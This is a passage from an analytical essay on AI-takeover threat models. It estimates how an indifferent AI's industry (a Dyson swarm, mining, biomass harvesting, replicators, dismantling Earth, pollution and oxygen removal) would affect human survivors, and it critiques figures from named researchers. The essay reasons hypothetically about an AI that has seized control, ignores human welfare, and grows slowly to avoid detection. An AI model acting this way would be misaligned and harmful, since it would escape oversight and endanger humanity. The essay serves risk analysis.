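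The AI would probably build closer to the Sun first, because a sphere at Mercury's distance catches the same light as one at Earth's distance with only about a seventh of the area. Survivors would then face darkness before heat from outside, although the AI might later add outer layers to use the heat from the inner ones.

### What crops would lose

No one has tested farming under a partly covered Sun, but research on nuclear winter offers a useful comparison because soot from burning cities would spread through the upper atmosphere and block sunlight around the world. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate simulations with models of major crops and ocean fish for hypothetical wars that would produce 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot.

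In the worst nuclear winter case, croplands received 85 percent less sunlight and 68 percent less rain by the end of the second year, and were 16 °C colder. Xia and colleagues estimated that global crop production would fall by 89 percent and that about three-quarters of humanity would starve. A swarm that blocks light and sends little heat back would have similar effects, but they would last as long as the collectors kept working, rather than fading as soot falls out of the air.

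If a swarm radiated heat evenly, fields would lose light but avoid severe cold. Harvests would probably be better than in an equally dim nuclear winter, where frost and drought cause much of the damage. The crop simulations can't be used to estimate how much better, because they combine darkness, cold and drought.

Even with an 89 percent loss, hand farming on today's cropland could feed about 175 million people, if they lived near the few places where crops grew. But the light would keep falling. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for the swarm, sunlight would be down by 37 percent a year before completion and 85 percent about two months before. The last outdoor harvest would probably come in one of the final two years before completion. After that, survivors would depend on stored food and whatever they could produce without sunlight.

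### Leaving a gap for Earth

A full swarm could in principle leave a gap that lets daylight through to Earth. At any one moment, the gap would need to pass only the share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts, about 4.5 × 10^-10. Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* for what the AI would give up. As Earth orbits the Sun, however, the line between them sweeps out a thin band, whose share of the whole sphere is Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun. That share is about 4 × 10^-5, roughly a hundred thousand times what the gap needs at any one moment.

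These fractions treat the Sun as a point, but it is 1.4 million kilometres wide, and light from its edges reaches Earth at a slant. At Mercury's distance, a gap of 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sphere would be about 4,900 kilometres across, the width of Mercury. When Mercury passes in front of the Sun, it blocks only about one part in 30,000 of the light, so a gap of that size would let through only about that fraction. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide and take up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. Over a year, it would sweep out a band covering 0.7 percent of the sphere. Extra collectors closer to Earth could catch most of the light that spilled past the planet, which would bring the loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure.

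Orbiting collectors couldn't stay out of the yearly band, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice. The AI could time their crossings to miss the line between the Sun and Earth, or turn each collector edge-on as it crossed. Very light sails could hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting, so they could stay out of the band permanently.

If the AI left a gap in its swarm of collectors to let daylight through, Earth would become far too hot unless the AI also redirected the swarm's waste heat. A swarm that radiated evenly in all directions would send Earth about 1,360 watts per square metre of infrared, and the gap would let in the same amount of sunlight. The planet would absorb about 578 watts per square metre instead of today's 238. Its surface would be at least 30 °C warmer than today even without a greenhouse effect, and about 70 °C warmer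 with the present one. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to give up the sunlight that passes through the gap and also point its radiators away from the planet. Whether it would do so is disputed.

Both measures would need constant upkeep. Lacki (2025) calculated in *Ground to Dust* that a full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself within about a year, because each collision would throw out fragments that smashed more collectors. Even a sparse swarm of a few hundred planet-sized objects at Earth's distance would start colliding within about a million years, according to *Dust to Dust* (2026). An AI would have to steer its collectors anyway to protect its power supply, but keeping them out of Earth's sunlight would be an extra requirement. If the AI stopped enforcing it, collectors would drift into the gap while the rest of the swarm kept working.

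## Mining, water and living matter

An AI would need Earth's metals, water and fuels for years before it could build much in space. The crust holds enough of most metals to keep an industry growing until its solar panels cover much of the land. Mining would affect survivors sooner than that, because the AI would probably take the richest and shallowest deposits first, and people without heavy machinery can't mine the rest.

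### Which metals run short

The plastic-film panels that would suit a fast-growing industry need batteries, converters and power lines. The table shows how much of each material the whole system would contain at four sizes, in millions of tonnes. The largest, 6 petawatts, would cover all land with panels. The last column gives the size at which the system would contain as much of each material as the world's present reserves.

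| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
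| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | Not reached |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | Not reached |

Caesium and iodine, which go into the solar panels' light-absorbing layers, would run short by the time power use reached four times today's level. Other designs could probably do without caesium, and the AI could extract iodine from seawater with more effort. Tin and nickel would run short at around 500 terawatts. Loose nodules in one region of the Pacific floor contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land. For tin, the AI would have to mine poorer deposits or redesign the panels.

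Reserves can run out while metal remains in the ground. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) treats them as an inventory whose size depends on drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand. Copper reserves would be gone when panels covered less than a fifth of the land. But Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, lists 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones, which together would nearly supply the 6-petawatt system. Aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the crust, can also replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium wire needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

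Metal shortages would therefore force the AI to change its designs and slow it down somewhat, but they probably wouldn't stop it before it ran out of land. The table covers only the power supply. Factories, vehicles and robots would need more metal, mostly steel.

### What would be left for people who wanted to rebuild

Copper ore contained about 2 percent metal in 1900 and about 0.5 percent today, so miners now process some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. An economy ten times as large would be mining ore of around 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Survivors with hand tools could get little copper from today's ore, and even less from the ore the AI left behind.

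Survivors' best source of metal would be scrap. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in wires, pipes and machines. That would be 1,000 tonnes each for 800,000 survivors. But the AI would have good reason to collect it too, because there is almost as much of it as there is copper in the world's reserves, and it doesn't have to be crushed and smelted from ore. The AI might strip the wiring from abandoned cities early, and after that most of the world's copper would be in machines the AI was using.

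Iron would be much easier to find. Even the poorer ores in use today contain 30 percent iron, and a small population would need very little. The difficulty would be fuel for smelting it.

Oil would be the hardest fuel to replace. About 1,500 billion barrels can still be recovered, roughly as much as people have already extracted. With present methods, building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and growth to about four times today's size would use up most of the rest. The last oil would be in places such as the Arctic and the deep sea, where survivors couldn't drill. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size.

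Recoverable coal deposits exceed 10 trillion tonnes, and people have burned only about 400 billion. An AI that switched to solar power early, perhaps because panels were quicker to build than mines, would leave most of the coal in the ground. Even if it burned a great deal, a small community could fuel its forges from a few shallow seams. A large industrial society would have to mine deep seams, which takes pumps, ventilation and many workers. The carbon dioxide from burning coal is a separate danger.

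Mines would take up little land compared with solar panels. Mining the copper for a 1-petawatt solar power system would leave at least 180 billion tonnes of crushed rock, enough to bury about 10,000 square kilometres ten metres deep, while the panels would cover 25 million square kilometres. The waste would also do harm far beyond the land it covers, because many copper ores contain sulphur, and rain falling on their waste produces acid that carries dissolved metals into rivers.

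### Fresh water

People already use more than 56 percent of the world's accessible fresh water, most of it for irrigation, according to *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015). An expanding industry would use water mainly for cooling. Evaporating a cubic metre of water absorbs about 2,450 megajoules, so removing one terawatt of heat this way would evaporate 13 cubic kilometres a year.

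After five doublings, when panels covered as much ground as today's crops, the industry would use 640 terawatts. Cooling it entirely by evaporation would take 8,300 cubic kilometres of water a year, about a fifth of what the world's rivers carry to the sea. A little over two doublings later, it would need the whole flow. The water would return as rain, but much of it would fall on the ocean or in other regions.

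Ore processing uses less water than evaporative cooling. Concentrating plants lose very roughly half a cubic metre of water per tonne of ore, so processing the ore to get the copper for a petawatt of solar power would take around 90 cubic kilometres in total, about as much as seven terawatts of evaporative cooling would use in a year. Ore processing could still dry up the rivers and wells around a mine, especially in Chile and Peru, where some of the largest copper deposits lie in or near deserts.

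The AI would have other ways to keep its machines cool:

- Seawater can carry heat away without evaporating. To remove one terawatt while warming by 10 °C, it would have to flow through the plants at 24,000 cubic metres per second, about an eighth of the Amazon. Coastal fish would suffer from the heat.
- Air can cool machines through metal radiators with fans. In the battery design for the film panels, such coolers account for about a tenth of the energy needed to make the batteries.
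- Desalinated seawater could supply evaporative coolers. Removing the salt takes around 11 megajoules per cubic metre, less than half a percent of the heat that the water would then absorb.

Because the AI would have easy alternatives to fresh water, a global shortage is unlikely to limit it. It would still take river water wherever that was quicker than building pipelines and desalination plants. People in dry valleys such as those of the Nile and Indus would be most at risk, since their farms depend on rain that falls far upstream.

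Drinking water would be easier to secure than irrigation. Where 700 millimetres of rain falls a year, two square metres of roof collect enough for one person to drink. An irrigated hectare can need 5,000 cubic metres or more. Survivors would therefore do best on rain-fed land, upstream of mines and factories. Some of the mountain farms that panels would reach last are in such places.

### Living matter as fuel

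Forests, grass and animals also contain energy that an AI could use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day, though he says he hadn't checked the calculation for years.

Schramski and colleagues estimate that all living matter holds 19 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10^21 joules). Spread over the world's land, that is about 130 megajoules per square metre. An average square metre of land receives around 15 megajoules of sunlight a day, so living matter holds as much energy as nearly nine days of sunlight on land. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, counted 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, about 470 billion of it on land. Leaving out life in the sea and deep underground lowers the figure to about seven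 days. If the AI also left roots and soil life in place, it would be about five.

The 19 zettajoules of energy in living matter is tiny compared with the available sunlight, though. Earth absorbs that much sunlight in 44 hours, and a complete Dyson swarm would collect it in 50 microseconds. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the speed gained by harvesting the biosphere "a rounding error" compared with the delay from keeping Earth liveable.

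Soares answers that the AI "can just harvest both", even though the Sun offers vastly more energy. On this view, an indifferent AI would harvest a forest if the wood yielded more energy than it took to collect. Wood yields far more. It holds about 19 megajoules per kilogram when dry, and moving it 1,000 kilometres by rail uses about 1 percent of that.

The 19 zettajoules of energy in living matter would last 30 years at today's rate of energy use, but only 11 months at 640 terawatts. The AI would therefore value this energy most while its industry was small, when it would also have coal, oil and gas that are easier to collect.

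At an efficiency of 35 percent, burning the vegetation on an average square metre would generate about 45 megajoules of electricity. Building film panels over the same square metre, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about 36 megajoules. The plants could therefore supply the energy to build the panels that replaced them. The panels would otherwise need about ten days to generate that energy themselves. Ten days is a small gain, but an AI that was clearing a forest for panels would already have the felled trees to burn.

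The AI would have no reason to let plants grow back as a source of energy. All the world's plants store about 2 zettajoules of energy a year, an average of 63 terawatts. Solar panels on the same land could deliver nearly 100 times as much.

The sea would be a much poorer source of fuel. Marine life contains only about 6 billion tonnes of carbon, and its energy per square metre of ocean equals roughly an hour of sunlight. An AI harvesting living things for fuel would probably leave fish alone long after it had taken the forests. Humans contain even less energy in total. The bodies of everyone now alive could run today's economy for 29 hours, so an AI wouldn't gain anything noticeable by burning a few survivors.

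Losing the forests would also leave survivors without firewood or charcoal, and soil would wash off bare hillsides into rivers. Schramski and colleagues estimate that people have removed 45 percent of living matter over the past 2,000 years, and say that nobody knows how much must remain to support human life. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that crops make up only about 2 percent of plant matter. A small population could in principle live off fields on an otherwise bare planet, but losing pollinators, wild food and stable soil would make outdoor farming much less dependable.

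### Machines that eat the biosphere

The harvest could go much faster if the AI had microscopic machines that built copies of themselves from living matter. Science fiction and some engineers call such machines "grey goo", but nobody has made them. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast they could consume the biosphere.

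Living matter would give self-copying machines both carbon and energy. If each machine took 100 seconds to copy itself, one machine and its copies could in theory convert all of it in about two hours. They would also have to spread, which at wind speed would take a month from one starting point but only minutes from a million well-spaced ones.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules, and calculates the time for the last doubling of their population as

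t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 T⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17).

E is the heat released in that doubling, in joules, and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. The first term in the denominator is what the planet radiates, and the second is the sunlight it receives. To keep the warming to about 4 °C, the last doubling would have to take 20 months. At 300 kelvins (27 °C), all the doublings slowed by heat would together take about seven months.

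These times are too long under the paper's own assumptions. The results imply that E is 5 × 10^23 joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But the machines could weigh at most 23 percent as much as the living matter, and the last doubling would build only half of them. That reduces the heat to about a ninth. Bar-On and colleagues found half as much carbon as Freitas assumed, which halves the remaining heat. With both corrections, the last doubling takes about a month, and the whole period limited by heat takes about two months.

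Other errors make the two-month estimate too short. The formula leaves out the climate feedbacks that increase the warming from waste heat, and including them would lengthen the estimate to between six and nine months for the same 4 °C of warming. Living matter contains only about a third of the energy that the machines would need to use all its carbon, so they would have to wait for sunlight to supply the rest.

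A two-hour conversion is impossible under any of these assumptions. Even if the machines took a whole day, they would release about 4,500 watts of heat per square metre of land, more than three times the strength of direct sunlight above the atmosphere, and the plants would burn before the machines could consume them. Over two months, the heat would average about 75 watts per square metre, which would be dangerous for people but probably tolerable for machines.

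Freitas was interested in slow growth because a careful attacker might use it to avoid detection. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Lorrey, 2000) quotes a message from the computer scientist Hal Finney, who objected that the 20-month case made no sense because people were bound to notice eventually. The objection is even stronger for an AI that has already won, because it would have nobody to hide from and no reason to limit warming to 4 °C.

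Similar machines could eat rock, but most rock contains very little chemical energy, so they would have to run on sunlight. If they covered all the world's land and captured 30 percent of the visible light, they would take about 2.6 years to convert a layer one centimetre thick. That would be enough to end outdoor farming everywhere. An AI without such machines could still strip the forests with saws, trucks and furnaces, but more slowly.

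### Taking the planet apart

An AI that had run out of easier material might want the rock under the survivors' feet. Lifting a kilogram from Earth's surface into space, far enough that it doesn't fall back, takes about 63 megajoules. The energy per kilogram falls as the planet shrinks. For a planet of mass M and radius R with the same density throughout, removing all of it takes

E = 3GM² / 5R,

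where G is the gravitational constant. This gives 2.2 × 10^32 joules. Earth's dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10^32, which is the Sun's whole output for a little over a week. The sunlight that Earth absorbs would take about 66 million years to provide as much, so only an AI with a large Dyson swarm could attempt it.

Waste heat would limit the pace, as with Mercury, so dismantling Earth would take far longer than a week. If each joule spent lifting material also released a joule of heat at the surface, and the surface stayed at 2,000 kelvins, the work would take about 17,000 years. Mercury would take 850 years under the same assumptions, and lifting a kilogram from its surface takes a seventh as much energy as lifting one from Earth's. An AI that wanted raw material would therefore have good reason to leave Earth until later.

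Survivors would die long before most of the planet was gone. Releasing about 7 petawatts of heat would make outdoor life deadly across much of the world, but at that rate the AI could lift only about 2.5 millimetres of rock a year from the whole surface. Removing even the top kilometre in 80 years would heat the ground to more than 700 °C. Sealed shelters would then fail at any depth, and none of the three grades of habitability would remain.

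## Changes to the air

Survivors living far from the AI's mines and panels would still breathe its exhaust. Carbon dioxide spreads around the planet within a year or two. But sulphur dioxide and most dust come down within days or weeks, so they do most of their damage in the region where they are emitted.

### Carbon dioxide

The air now holds about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, or 3.3 trillion tonnes. Fossil fuels add about 38 billion tonnes a year, and plants and seawater absorb roughly half of that. An AI short of solar panels could burn coal, which is plentiful, but Binder warns that burning it on a large scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

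The damage would depend on how many times the industry doubled before it stopped burning coal. The table starts from an industry that uses 20 terawatts, all from coal, and doubles every year. Each megajoule of heat from coal releases about 95 grams of carbon dioxide. About nine-tenths of the gas would still be in the air at each stage, because plants and oceans would have had little time to absorb it. The last column assumes the middle estimate used earlier, 3 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

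| Doublings on coal | Power (terawatts) | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Eventual warming above today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 500 | 0.7 °C |
| 4 | 320 | 580 | 1.3 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 740 | 2.3 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1,050 | 3.9 °C |
| Nearly 8, when recoverable coal runs out | 4,900 | 2,800 | 8 °C |

Three or four doublings on coal would do less harm than one might expect from Binder's warning. The doublings in the later rows would be catastrophic but are less likely. By the fifth doubling, coal mines would have to produce more than 100 times what they do now, and an AI that could build solar panels quickly would probably have switched to them. Natural gas releases about 40 percent less carbon dioxide for the same heat, but it would run out soon after the fifth doubling.

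Slower growth would make the air worse at any given size of industry. An industry that doubled every two years would burn twice as much coal to reach 640 terawatts as one that doubled every year. The carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet long after the AI stopped burning coal. At 640 terawatts, the burning would release 1.25 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, and the accumulated carbon dioxide would trap another 2.9.

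An industry that ran entirely on sunlight would still emit some carbon dioxide. Making cement requires heating limestone, which gives off the gas whatever the source of the heat. Cement works now release about 1.6 billion tonnes a year this way. If that rate doubled every year for five years, the emissions would add only about 9 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air.

Outdoors, rising carbon dioxide would harm people through heat long before the gas itself became dangerous to breathe. Some laboratory tests have found that people make worse decisions at 1,000 to 2,500 parts per million, but others have found no effect. The American workplace limit is 5,000 parts per million over an eight-hour day, and 40,000 is immediately dangerous. Burning all recoverable coal would leave the air below the workplace limit, though shelters with poor ventilation could easily exceed it.

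### Could industry use up the oxygen?

Several well-known AI researchers have suggested that machines might take the oxygen people breathe. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. Humans realise too late that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, then gradually run out. Critch doesn't explain how the oxygen is lost or give any figures.

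In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that follows an instruction too literally. Asked to reverse ocean acidification, the AI finds an efficient catalytic reaction that also consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people die over several hours.

The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that a superintelligence might remove oxygen to keep metal from corroding. He considers it much more likely that humanity would die from a side effect nobody could predict.

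The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10^18 kilograms of oxygen, and ordinary industry would hardly reduce it. In *The global oxygen budget and its future projection* (2018), Huang, Huang and colleagues studied the oxygen used by fires, fossil fuels, people and livestock. According to Xinhua's *Burning fossil fuels contributes most to global oxygen drop* (2018), they projected that oxygen would fall from 20.946 to 20.825 percent of the air by 2100. That is a loss of about 0.6 percent of the oxygen, even with yearly consumption rising to 100 billion tonnes.

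Burning any common fuel uses about one kilogram of oxygen for every 13 megajoules of heat. Burning all the world's recoverable coal, oil and gas would therefore use about 2 × 10^16 kilograms, less than 2 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Burning every living thing on Earth would use a little over 0.1 percent. Without plants, nothing would replace the oxygen that rock absorbs as it weathers, but weathering would take millions of years to use up the rest.

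Making metals can add oxygen to the air. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and smelting it with electricity instead of coal releases about 0.43 kilograms of oxygen for each kilogram of iron. Smelting the iron for a 6-petawatt solar power system this way would release about 70 billion tonnes of oxygen, or 0.006 percent of the amount already in the air. If all that iron later rusted, it would absorb the same amount. Iron-air batteries also release any oxygen they absorb.

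Mining could in principle remove a dangerous amount of oxygen from the air, because the iron in basalt, a common volcanic rock, can take up about 10 grams of oxygen per kilogram of rock. To absorb a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen, the AI would have to crush a layer of basalt nearly 70 metres thick over an area equal to all the world's land, and the powder would have to react completely. Survivors would lose their farmland long before oxygen fell that far.

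### How much oxygen people need

Air pressure falls with altitude, so each breath in the mountains contains less oxygen. The table compares oxygen loss at sea level with living at higher altitudes today, allowing for the water vapour that the lungs add to each breath.

| Oxygen lost | Breathing at sea level would resemble |
|---|---|
| 2% | Climbing about 150 metres |
| 25% | Mexico City, at 2,240 metres |
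| 40% | El Alto in Bolivia, at about 4,100 metres |
| 50% | La Rinconada in Peru, at about 5,100 metres |
| 70% | The summit of Everest |

Russell's figure is therefore wrong. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would make breathing at sea level feel like breathing in Mexico City, where millions of people live. People already living at high altitude would have to move lower. The error doesn't affect his argument that no one can list every side effect an AI should avoid.

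La Rinconada, a gold-mining town, is usually described as the highest permanent settlement in the world. A breath there contains about half as much oxygen as one at sea level, and many residents have chronic mountain sickness, in which the blood thickens with too many red cells. Losing half the atmosphere's oxygen would therefore be close to the limit for long-term survival at sea level, and many people's health would suffer before then.

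Oxygen loss might leave survivors unable to cook over a campfire or heat a forge before it made breathing difficult. Removing a quarter of the oxygen while leaving the nitrogen would lower oxygen's share of the air from 21 percent to about 16.6 percent, and wood stops burning steadily at around 16 percent. Wood burns in thin mountain air because oxygen's share there is still 21 percent.

### Removing oxygen on purpose

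Removing half the oxygen in the atmosphere would mean separating 6 × 10^17 kilograms of it from the air. This takes around 0.8 megajoules per kilogram, so an AI using 5 petawatts would need about three years. It would then have to store the oxygen. As a liquid, the oxygen would cover the whole planet a metre deep, and it would boil away unless the AI kept it below −183 °C.

Launching the oxygen into space would prevent its return. At 63 megajoules per kilogram, this would take about 240 years, even if the launchers wasted no energy. Binding the oxygen to crushed basalt would be faster. Grinding rock to a fine powder takes roughly 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, so grinding enough to absorb half the oxygen would take about 40 years, not counting the energy for digging and moving the rock.

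In either case, the power supply would harm survivors first. If the 5 petawatts came from reactors or from space, the resulting heat would eventually warm the planet by about 6 °C or more. If the power came from solar panels on land, they would cover most of Earth's land.

A catalyst like the one Russell imagines could greatly reduce the energy needed to remove oxygen, because it would speed up a reaction that supplied its own energy. The oxygen would still need something to react with, and the air has plenty of nitrogen. Together with water, the two gases can form dilute nitric acid with almost no net input of energy, but no known catalyst makes this happen quickly at ordinary temperatures. If an AI found one, the acid would make ocean acidification worse, so the catalyst would be a poor answer to the request in Russell's example.

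The AI would also have little reason to remove oxygen to prevent rust, the motive Tegmark suggested. Protecting metal with paint, stainless steel and dry buildings takes far fewer resources than changing the atmosphere. An industry that doubled every year would probably replace many of its machines before rust mattered. Survivors are therefore very unlikely to die from oxygen loss, especially in the first decades after a takeover.

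### Poisonous exhaust

Pollution is a much more realistic danger because it requires no special project. Critch and Tsimerman write that pollution that poisons humans is "of no consequence to machines". Filters take materials to build and energy to run. Equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust typically uses 1 or 2 percent of the plant's output. Human operators install it because laws meant to protect people require it, but an indifferent AI would leave it out to save electricity.

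The AI would still control pollution that harmed its own equipment. Dust reduces the output of solar panels and ruins chips during manufacture, and acid gases corrode wiring. Smelters can also turn sulphur dioxide into sulphuric acid, which dissolves copper from poor ores. But once the AI had enough acid, it would have little reason to capture the rest of the gas. It could protect a chip factory by filtering the incoming air while the smelter next door kept polluting the air outside.

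The nickel and copper smelters at Sudbury, in Ontario, Canada, show how far the damage can reach. In the 1960s, they released about 2.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Decades of fumes, together with logging and fires, left about 200 square kilometres almost bare and damaged the vegetation on another 800. Acid rain affected some 7,000 lakes across about 17,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 74 kilometres. Many lakes and hillsides have partly recovered since the smelters cut their emissions.

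An AI's smelters could release far more sulphur dioxide. A petawatt of solar power would need about 880 million tonnes of copper. Common copper ores contain about as much sulphur as copper, and each tonne of sulphur makes two tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Smelting that much copper from such ores without filters would release nearly 1.8 billion tonnes of the gas, half of it during the last doubling of solar capacity. If that doubling took a year, the smelters would release about 350 times as much that year as Sudbury did in its worst years, and roughly ten times what all human activity releases now.

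If each Sudbury's worth of gas damaged as large an area as Sudbury's smelters did, the total would be about 6 million square kilometres, or 4 percent of the world's land. This estimate is rough because Sudbury's damage built up over decades and some of the AI's smelters would share a region. People downwind could lose their crops and fish and develop lung disease, but most of the world's land would escape the worst effects.

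Lead stays in the ground long after its source shuts down. In Kabwe, Zambia, a lead mine and smelter operated with few pollution controls for most of the twentieth century and closed in 1994. Decades later, children in nearby neighbourhoods still had dangerous amounts of lead in their blood, mainly from dust and soil. Lead rarely kills adults quickly, but it damages children's brains, so a small community could farm contaminated land for years without knowing why its children were struggling to learn. The heaviest contamination usually lies within a few kilometres of the source, but traces can travel as far as Greenland, where the ice contains lead from Roman smelters.

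Radioactive pollution would depend on how much the AI relied on nuclear reactors. Supplying 640 terawatts of electricity would take 640,000 reactors of one gigawatt each. Human-run power reactors have had two very large releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the AI's reactors would have about 64 such accidents a year. If each contaminated an area the size of Chernobyl's exclusion zones, about 4,700 square kilometres, they would contaminate about 300,000 square kilometres a year, or 0.2 percent of the world's land.

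An AI would want to prevent accidents that destroyed its reactors or released radiation that damaged its electronics, so it might have fewer accidents than human operators. But it would have no reason to keep radioactive waste out of a river that only survivors used. People could live in many of the contaminated places, at a higher risk of cancer, but without instruments they couldn't tell which places were safe.

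Some emissions would cause harm worldwide. Some chlorine-containing refrigerants and solvents destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Governments phased out most of them to protect people and crops. An AI that found them useful might make them again, although the stronger ultraviolet light would also age its plastic panels faster.

### Cooling the planet with reflective particles

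An AI could cool the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. In 1991, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree the following year. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so an AI would have to keep replacing them. Each degree of lasting cooling would take very roughly 10 million tonnes a year.

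Whether an AI would want to cool the planet depends on its source of power. A reactor that makes steam at 600 kelvins gains about 0.3 percent in output for each degree of cooling, or about 2 terawatts for an industry that generates 640 terawatts. Flying 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere would take perhaps 15 gigawatts, less than a hundredth of that gain. A reactor-powered AI might therefore cool the planet for its own benefit, even though warming would reduce its output only slightly.

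A solar-powered AI would gain less from cooling the planet. Cooling it by 1 °C would mean reflecting about 0.5 percent of the sunlight it now absorbs. Common silicon panels produce about 0.4 percent more power for each degree they cool, so the loss of light would slightly outweigh the gain. The AI would probably not dim the sunlight unless it needed to prevent other damage, such as rising seas around its ports.

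Moderate cooling from particles could help survivors. Offsetting most of the 3 °C of warming from a 640-terawatt reactor industry could keep more farmland usable and make heatwaves less deadly. But weaker sunlight evaporates less water, so cancelling the warming this way would leave the world drier on average and could weaken the monsoons. Sulphate particles also damage the ozone layer.

The AI might also cool the planet too much. Its reactors would keep benefiting as temperatures fell below today's level, but northern farms would begin to fail. Sulphur dioxide alone could cool the planet only so far, because at higher doses the droplets it forms grow larger, reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. For the same reason, it couldn't offset the heat from an industry that released tens of petawatts.

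Unfiltered smelters would also cool the planet by accident, since sulphur dioxide forms reflective droplets near the ground too. Survivors would breathe those droplets, and rain would wash them out within days or weeks. If the AI moved its smelting into space, the haze would clear almost at once, and the warming it had offset would begin to appear. Stopping the stratospheric spraying would have a similar effect over a few years. Farmers who had chosen their land and seed for a cooler climate might have only a few seasons to adapt to several degrees of warming.

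## How soon each limit would be reached, and what could reverse

If an automated industry starts at humanity's present 20 terawatts and keeps doubling, the planet would become too hot for outdoor life almost anywhere only about seven doublings after the first great loss of farmland. The table lists the number of doublings to each limit and converts it to time for three doubling times. Two years is at the slow end of the estimates for an industry that uses today's machines, and one year is a middle estimate. Two weeks is close to the shortest time in which film solar panels could supply the energy needed to double their own capacity.

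| Limit | Power | Doublings | Doubling every two years | Every year | Every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels cover as much ground as today's crops | 640 TW | 5 | 10 years | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| Enough heat for 6 °C of warming, with feedbacks | 3.5–5 PW | 7.5–8 | 15–16 years | 7.5–8 years | 15–16 weeks |
| Panels cover all land | 6 PW | 8.2 | 16 years | 8 years | 16 weeks |
| Enough heat for 12 °C, with feedbacks | 7–11 PW | 8.5–9 | 17–18 years | 8.5–9 years | 17–18 weeks |
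| Enough heat for 6 °C, without feedbacks | 10.4 PW | 9 | 18 years | 9 years | 18 weeks |
| Enough heat for 12 °C, without feedbacks | 21.5 PW | 10 | 20 years | 10 years | 20 weeks |
| Enough heat for a moist greenhouse, without feedbacks | 88 PW | 12 | 24 years | 12 years | 24 weeks |

The panel rows measure electricity, while the warming rows measure all the heat that industry releases. An industry that drew 20 terawatts of electricity from reactors would release about 60 terawatts of heat, so it would reach the level in each warming row about 1.6 doublings sooner.

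Ground-based solar panels can't supply enough power for an industry to reach the last row of the table. They would run out of land at 6 petawatts, and covering the oceans as well would raise the total only to about 20. To grow further, the AI would need breeder reactors, fusion or power beamed down from space. The two-week column is doubtful from that point on, because growth that fast depends on cheap film panels.

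Solar panels alone could still cause much of the first 6 °C of warming. If they covered all the land and absorbed an extra 30 watts per square metre everywhere, as they would on farmland, they would add about 4.5 petawatts of heat, enough for roughly 6 °C of warming with feedbacks. Panels would add less heat over forests, which are darker than crops, and more over deserts. Floating panels would add little because the sea is already dark.

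Growth might also speed up. If industry doubled yearly at first and its growth rate doubled after every three doublings, solar panels would cover as much area as today's crops after four years and all land after five. About four months later, industry would release enough heat to warm Earth by 12 °C, even without feedbacks. Survivors who extrapolated from the first few years would expect the later limits much too late.

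### Starting from a thousandth of today's industry

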